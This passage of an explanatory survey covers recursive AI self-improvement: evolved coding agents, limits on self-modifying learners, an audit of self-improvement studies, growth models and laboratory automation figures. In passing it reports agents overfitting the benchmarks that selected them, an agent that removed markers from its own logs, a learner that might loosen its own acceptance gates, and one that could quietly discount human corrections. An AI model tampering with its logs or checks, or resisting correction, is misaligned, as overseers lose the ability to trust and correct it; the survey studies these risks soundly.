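A search guided only by agents' own scores would choose A for its next attempts. But B might have a clumsy, flexible design that later agents can easily extend, while A might be a set of tricks that work only together. AM's short Lisp definitions and the Picbreeder networks were also easy to extend, since small changes to them often produced something useful.

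*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, exact knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But exact knowledge would require knowing how future descendants will turn out. In practice, the system estimates the measure from the descendants it has already tested, so for a newly created agent it has only that agent's own score.

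Of several 2026 systems that take these ideas further, *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports the most striking scores. Its accuracy rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search. According to the audit of self-improvement research by Chen and colleagues, it gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks that the search had not used. An agent evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine for comparison lost 3.4 points on one of them. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks explain some of the gap, but the agents had clearly adapted to the tasks used for selection.

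*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at modifying itself. This makes sense only for coding, since an agent that gets better at judging poems need not get better at editing software. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that writes modifications in one program, so it can edit both. The *Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets its evaluators evolve too, and checks each new evaluator against a fixed set of reference labels. Its evolved theorem prover scored higher than one designed by people only when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored 4.03 and 4.08.

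Evolving an agent's software may not be the best use of the money. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which evolving the software did not consistently beat giving the original agent more attempts or more time to think with the same budget.

### When self-modification destroys the guarantee

The machines above evaluate a rewrite by its effect on a test or on expected utility. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied how a series of such rewrites affects a learner's ability to generalize. Their learner must prove that each change raises its utility, but this utility depends on finite evidence, such as its score on a particular set of examples.

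A learner that changes how it learns may lose the guarantee of *distribution-free learnability*. A family of hypotheses has this property if some number of examples is enough for the learner to get close to the best hypothesis in the family with high probability. That number may depend on the required accuracy but not on the source of the examples. It is a classical theorem that a family has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the family can label in every possible way.

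A learner that rewrites itself moves from one family of hypotheses to another, so Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to the combined family of all the hypotheses it could ever reach. They show that the guarantee holds exactly when this combined family has a finite VC dimension. If it does, the learner might as well have started with the whole family. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of cases that the learner could label in every possible way. As in the problem with three yes-or-no inputs, the labels for some of these cases carry no information about the rest.

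Limiting each family's capacity separately isn't enough, because a family with a single hypothesis has the smallest possible capacity, but a learner that can move to any such family can reach every hypothesis.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It computes a polynomial of degree d and uses the sign of the result as the label. Such a polynomial crosses zero at most d times, so it can label any d + 1 numbers in every possible way, but not d + 2. The learner can change itself in two ways:

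- It can switch to a different method for fitting the polynomial. This affects how it searches but not which labelings it can produce.
- It can raise the degree by one, which never worsens the best possible fit and may improve it.

With 100 training examples, a polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels, including random ones. Each increase in degree up to that point could reduce training error and so look like progress. The generalization guarantee holds if the designer caps the degree in advance, but not if the degree can grow without limit.

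The general proof that learning breaks down needs a stronger assumption, that the learner's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. A learner whose utility depends only on fit gains nothing by raising the degree once it fits its data perfectly. Engineers rarely reward capacity directly, so the theorem on its own doesn't show that ordinary self-improving systems will keep raising their capacity until learning breaks down.

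### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the guarantee. The learner sets aside validation examples and accepts a change only if it passes both of these gates:

- **Validation:** the error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** every hypothesis in the new family belongs to a reference family of limited capacity, fixed before anyone looks at the validation examples.

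Here ε is the largest gap likely between validation error and true error for any hypothesis in the reference family. The old version's validation error may be too high by as much as ε, and the new version's too low by as much as ε. Requiring validation error to drop by 2ε + τ therefore ensures that the true error, or *risk*, falls by at least τ. Because ε applies to the whole reference family at once, the learner can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes.

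The rule also limits how many changes the learner can accept. If the starting risk is R₀ and the lowest risk in the reference family is R*, the number of accepted changes is at most

(R₀ − R*) / τ

If the starting risk is 0.30 and the best reachable risk is 0.10, the risk can fall by at most 0.20. With a margin τ of 0.02, each accepted change lowers the risk by at least 0.02, so the learner can accept at most 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 changes.

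Ten changes is optimistic if the validation set is small. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n) for capacity K, n validation examples and a failure probability δ. If the factor is 1, K = 100 and δ = 0.05, then with a million examples ε is about 0.01, and the measured error has to drop by 0.04 with each change. It can fall by only about 0.22 in total, so the rule allows at most five changes. With 10,000 examples, the required drop is about 0.22, so the rule would usually reject even a change that took the learner straight to the best hypothesis.

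The limit applies to one reference family. More data can justify a larger family with a lower best risk, and a smaller τ allows more but smaller steps. The rule also rejects changes that make the learner worse only temporarily. If agent B in the table above scored below its parent, the rule would reject it and lose the descendants that made it valuable. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such agents, but as a result it has no guarantee.

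The rule itself also needs protection, because a learner that could edit its gates might find that loosening them raises its utility. Wang and colleagues say that the rule must either stay fixed or allow only edits that preserve the capacity limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect whatever enforces this. The agent that removed the markers from its logs is a small example of the tampering they have in mind.

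### Large networks generalize anyway

One objection is that modern neural networks have enormous capacity and can fit random labels, yet still do well on new data with far fewer examples than the theorem implies they should need. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network's success depends on favorable biases and on structure in the data, and that neither gives a general guarantee once the learner can keep changing its own family of hypotheses.

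This is correct, but a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data is a strong requirement. The family of all computer programs has infinite capacity, yet the simplicity bound applies to every program in it, with a penalty that grows with the program's length. A learner could keep moving to longer programs, as long as each one lowered the training error by more than it raised the penalty. The number of examples it needed would be unknown in advance, but it would always have a guarantee for its current program.

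Such a learner must still keep the language in which it measures length fixed. If it could redefine the language after seeing the data, it could give any hypothesis it chose a one-letter name and count it as simple. The theorem is therefore too strict a test of whether a self-modifying learner can succeed, but it correctly implies that something must limit the choice of hypotheses and that the learner must not be free to loosen that limit.

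Experiments with agents also support this conclusion. RRSI, a 2026 system, penalizes changes to an agent's software that help only on the benchmark being used. Chen and colleagues report that the version without these penalties got the highest score, 92.8, on the tasks used for selection, but scored 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the unmodified agent. The penalties serve roughly the same purpose as the capacity gate, although nobody knows how to calculate the VC dimension of a coding agent. Wang and colleagues regard finding a usable substitute as the main open problem.

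A learner can also damage itself by reducing its own memory capacity. Suppose the true rule labels a whole number positive if it is at or above some threshold. The family of such rules has a VC dimension of only 1, and an ordinary computer learns it easily. A learner that rewrites itself to use a fixed number of memory states can't store an arbitrarily large threshold, so it is no longer guaranteed to learn the rule. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) raises the concern that a learner may gradually give less weight to human corrections because they lower its reward. It could keep passing every test of its present behavior while becoming harder to correct.

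### How many studies tested the recursion?

In an audit finished in October 2026, Chen and colleagues checked what evidence researchers offer when they say a system improves itself recursively. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to October 17. They found 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They kept the 114 that ran an improvement loop and reported the results. Ninety of these described their own system as recursively self-improving.

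They graded each study on 30 items, such as whether the final test used tasks that had not been used to select changes. An AI assistant did most of the grading. A person then graded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of them. The grades that no person checked are therefore rather unreliable, and seem too generous about the quality of the final tests.

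By those grades, 60 percent of the 90 studies tested the final system on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. In the sample that people checked, the figures were 45 and 14 percent, respectively.

A single run can mislead because a loop accepts changes even when none of them helps. Suppose a loop tries 99 useless changes, each scored with an independent random error, and accepts any that beats the current best score. On average it accepts 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, changes, and each one raises the measured score without improving the learner.

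A second person, working independently, classified how the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure had tested it:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Old and new improver, same start, same budget | 4 |
| Old and new improver, same start, budget not shown to be equal | 3 |
| Whole run with a changing improver against one with a fixed improver | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

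Chen and colleagues use an example to show why improvers should be compared from the same starting point. Two systems, A and B, both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 points when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. If the early improver happened to work on A and the later one on B, the later one would look far better, even though the two are equally good. More runs with the same pairing wouldn't reveal this, because the early improver would never work on B.

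Fair comparisons have given mixed results. MetaRSI used its original improver on one copy of a released model and its updated improver on another. The copy trained by the updated improver gained 7.2 points, and the other gained 4.9. STOP, an early system that applies a code-improving program to its own code, got better at improving other programs with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² is an agent that rewrites the software of AI research agents. Its researchers compared a version the system discovered with one designed by people. After three runs each, the two ended at 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers called inconclusive.

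The audit counted only what papers reported, and its search missed work that uses other words for the same thing, so the other systems may also have improved their improvers. A fair comparison requires far fewer resources than building such a system, so it is hard to see why so few researchers who claim a better improver have run one.

### Structural and effective recursion

Duan, Liu and colleagues drew a distinction in September 2026 that makes these claims easier to sort. In *The Last AI Built by Humans*, they ordered self-improvement into five levels, which run from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself, as *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarizes them. They then divided the fifth level in two. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains the difference:

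- Recursion is *structural* if the system changes its own improvement mechanism, and later rounds inherit and use the change.
- It is *effective* if the change also leads to better successors, on comparable budgets and by an independent assessment.

A system can have structural recursion without effective recursion. EURISKO could edit its own control code, but every edit made things worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine is clearly structurally recursive, since each child inherits the code with which it will write its own children. Its ablation makes effective recursion plausible but doesn't meet the definition, because it lacks a comparison from the same starting point. MetaRSI's result is evidence of effective recursion over one step.

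*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes nearly the same division for robots, with one level for lasting changes to the improvement process and a higher one for changes shown to work under controlled conditions. Wide agreement on definitions should make it harder to claim that a system has a better improvement process just because it can edit that process.

Even effective recursive self-improvement may only make a learner faster at finding solutions it could already reach. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows this with small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven operations. Each operation can be "and", "or" or "exclusive or", which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 programs. Trying them in order took an average of 1,094 checks to find the right one. A search that used each failed check to rule out other candidates needed about 10, but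 it could find only the same 2,187 programs. When the search could change only four of the operations, it could reach only 81 programs, no matter how efficient it was.

This toy problem involves no learning, and in practice a hundredfold gain in efficiency can matter more than a wider range. But the example suggests checking whether any given self-modification raised the hit rate or removed a restriction. Duan and colleagues consider it an open question whether effective changes can reliably build on one another over many generations.

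## How fast improvements compound

Good argued that an intelligence explosion would occur but did not specify how fast improvements would come. A simple model can be used to calculate this by assuming that a better learner does more research per month, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

Let A be the quality of the learner's software, such as the amount of work it does per hour on the same chips, and let E be all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

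A = E^r

so each doubling of total effort doubles the quality r times. It also assumes that the learner does all the research itself, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A.

Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. By then the learner works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

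| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings take only 3.4 years, so the model predicts infinite quality on a particular date. Software quality also grows without limit at r = 0.5, but by the same amount every year.

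### The time to go around the loop

The model leaves out experiments, hardware, data and evaluation time. At r = 2, the 21st doubling would take less than nine hours, which would have to be enough time to build, test and deploy a new version.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one loop takes the *generation time*, and shows that quality can reach infinity on a finite date only if this time shrinks toward zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply quality by 2, 4, 16 and 256. That is faster than exponential growth, and after a year the software is 32,768 times as good, but its quality is finite on every date. The paper predicts that such a period will end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

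It also shows that whether A reaches infinity in finite time depends on the form of the equation. The model above amounts to dA/dt = k · A^(2 − 1/r), and A reaches infinity in finite time whenever the exponent is above 1. If growth is instead proportional to A · log A, A still grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at all times. Growth could take this second form if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew.

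Rapid progress can also make a self-improvement loop look stronger than it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number that is above 1 when improvements amplify one another, as in Turing's analogy of an atomic pile. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for example because a company keeps buying more chips. And the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

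### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) draws heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI made a year earlier. Those estimates of r were roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision. For AI research as a whole, Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centered on 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top, so the range hardly narrows down what would happen.

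Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used data from the AI industry in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When software and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. By one estimate of software progress, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level falls to a third each year. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If software and effort are both taken to grow threefold a year, r is 1, which is the dividing line.

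Other published estimates of software progress move r a long way, if effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | first stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | first stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | all of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | all of training | 2.1 |

Recent effort may have grown more than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

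Some software improvements help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that efficiency had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. Chips and algorithms have improved together in the past, so a value of r estimated from those years may be too high for a learner whose hardware stays the same.

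### Would more researchers wait for chips?

Davidson has described a company that runs millions of automated researchers in parallel. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he puts the number of top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations in only the "double digits". But AI researchers need to run experiments, and by one Epoch AI estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

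How much extra researchers would help without extra chips depends on how well one can replace the other. A common formula for research effort is

(½ · N^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where N is the number of researchers, C is the computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The value of ρ sets how easily researchers can replace computing:

| ρ | Effort with 100 times the researchers and the same chips | Limit with endless researchers |
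|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 times | none |
| close to 0 | 10 times | none |
| −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using a decade of data on four leading laboratories. One version of their analysis found that researchers can easily replace computing. The other, which accounted for experiments needing more computing as the best models get larger, found that the two are complements, as in the last two rows. Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

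The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment has to be. If a test on a small model predicts what will happen in a large one, a laboratory can run thousands of tests, and clever researchers can learn more from each. If ideas have to be tried at close to full size, the number of chips limits how fast research can go. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, so they were not yet good at using small tests to save computing.

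More historical data probably won't settle the matter, because laboratories have usually added staff and computing together. Cunningham and colleagues would like a laboratory to randomly assign more staff to some teams and more computing to others. A cheaper alternative would be for managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

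Adding researchers also has diminishing returns, since researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. For example, if a million automated researchers replaced 50 people of equal ability, there would be 20,000 times as many researchers. But if output grows only with the square root of their number, they would produce about 141 times as much.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's part in its own research. Most of those in this table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*:

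| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May |
| Merged code per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 times as much, second quarter |
| Staff's estimate of their output with AI, compared with none | not given | 4 times, March |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | about 3-fold, May 2025 | about 52-fold, April |
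| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August |

None of these figures measures how fast AI improves. Lines of code are a poor guide to value, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true value to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

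The 52-fold speedup comes from a task with a fixed goal. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. The result is good evidence that newer models are much better at this kind of search, where the evaluator is quick and hard to game.

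For the 26 percent figure, Anthropic used a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured area. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it.

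A company's model is not an ideal judge of that company's automation, though people could check a sample of its ratings. The scale also has a threshold. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement would move them all across it at once, so the jump from under 1 to 26 percent says little about the size of the improvement. And if Claude did 26 percent of the work in no time at all while the rest went on as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. (AI also helps with most of the rest, so the true effect could be larger.)

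Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is more mixed than its headline result. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

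The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. This shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending measures an input to research rather than its results. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

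Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI, though a smaller acceleration could still have occurred.

### Which steps speed up when code is cheap

A fourfold gain in people's output and less than a doubling of progress can both be true, because writing code is only one step. In this made-up research project, AI makes it ten times as fast:

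| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 10 days | 1 day |
| Review the code | 2 days | 2 days |
| Run the experiments | 8 days | 8 days |
| Interpret the results and choose what to do next | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total | 25 days | 16 days |

Suppose the code takes 40% of a project's time, and that part becomes ten times faster. The project then finishes 1.56 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up when one part gets faster.

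The other steps can also get slower. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. AI can take over some of the reviewing, but in a test on past changes, an automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude.

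Training runs and experiments speed up only if the new code is more efficient or the laboratory has more chips. Some evaluations also have a minimum length, such as tests of whether an agent can work reliably for a week. But faster coding makes some work worthwhile that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

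*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents that optimize algorithms to robots that help pick apples. A robot with a short reach quickly clears the lowest branches and then has nothing left to pick, however many copies of it there are. A taller robot starts a new burst of picking. Progress from such agents would come in spurts, and each spurt could look like the start of much larger gains.

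Physical limits can also end a spurt. If code uses 50 percent of the chips' capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined these effects in a test for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply the response at each link in the loop. If the product is above 1, improvements speed up later ones enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

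They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before. For the next doubling to take no longer than the last, those 4.5 points must also double the rate of research, which is about 15 percent more research effort per point.

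Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If staff now produce four times as much, as they told Anthropic, each point added about 9 percent to their output. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48 percent, less than the 100 percent needed to keep the pace steady. If the number of staff and chips stayed fixed, every doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

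This conclusion depends heavily on r, so it is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. At r = 2.1, the highest value in the table of estimates, each doubling of efficiency would need to raise research effort by only 39 percent, so a 48 percent rise would be enough. The average also hides any recent change. If output had risen 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then reached four times its starting level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18 percent per point, above the threshold.

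Their conclusion is also more likely because the fourfold figure is probably too high and describes only people's output, not all of research. An older estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor accounts for the same share of research effort, a fourfold gain in labor raises effort by only about 59 percent over the 16 points, or 3 percent per point, which is too little to sustain the loop even at r = 2.1. The loop therefore probably was not self-sustaining on average over this period, but nobody outside the laboratories has the data to rule out that it recently became self-sustaining.

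Two of the paper's researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They see several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The test also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone could not, but it would be slower because data centers take time to build. Local opposition is already an obstacle. At least 20 American data center projects fell through in the first three months of 2026.

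An acceleration might also stay narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these are among the easiest to test. AI could become much better at optimizing code and solving mathematical problems while improving slowly at work where good data are scarce and results are hard to check. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise argues that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence.

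### Forecasts of acceleration

People who expect rapid acceleration mostly reason from the trend in automation. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven, and that none of its measures has leveled off yet. It argues that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgment, because each person could direct far more work. It thinks AI development will probably become largely automated while people still set the direction, and that full automation is possible.

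Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In May 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

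These are forecasts of automation, which would lead to a lasting acceleration only if r is high enough and a shortage of chips doesn't hold the researchers back. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance of acceleration more directly. The median estimate that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029 was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). Both groups answered before most of the rise in automation that Anthropic has since reported, so they might give higher figures now.
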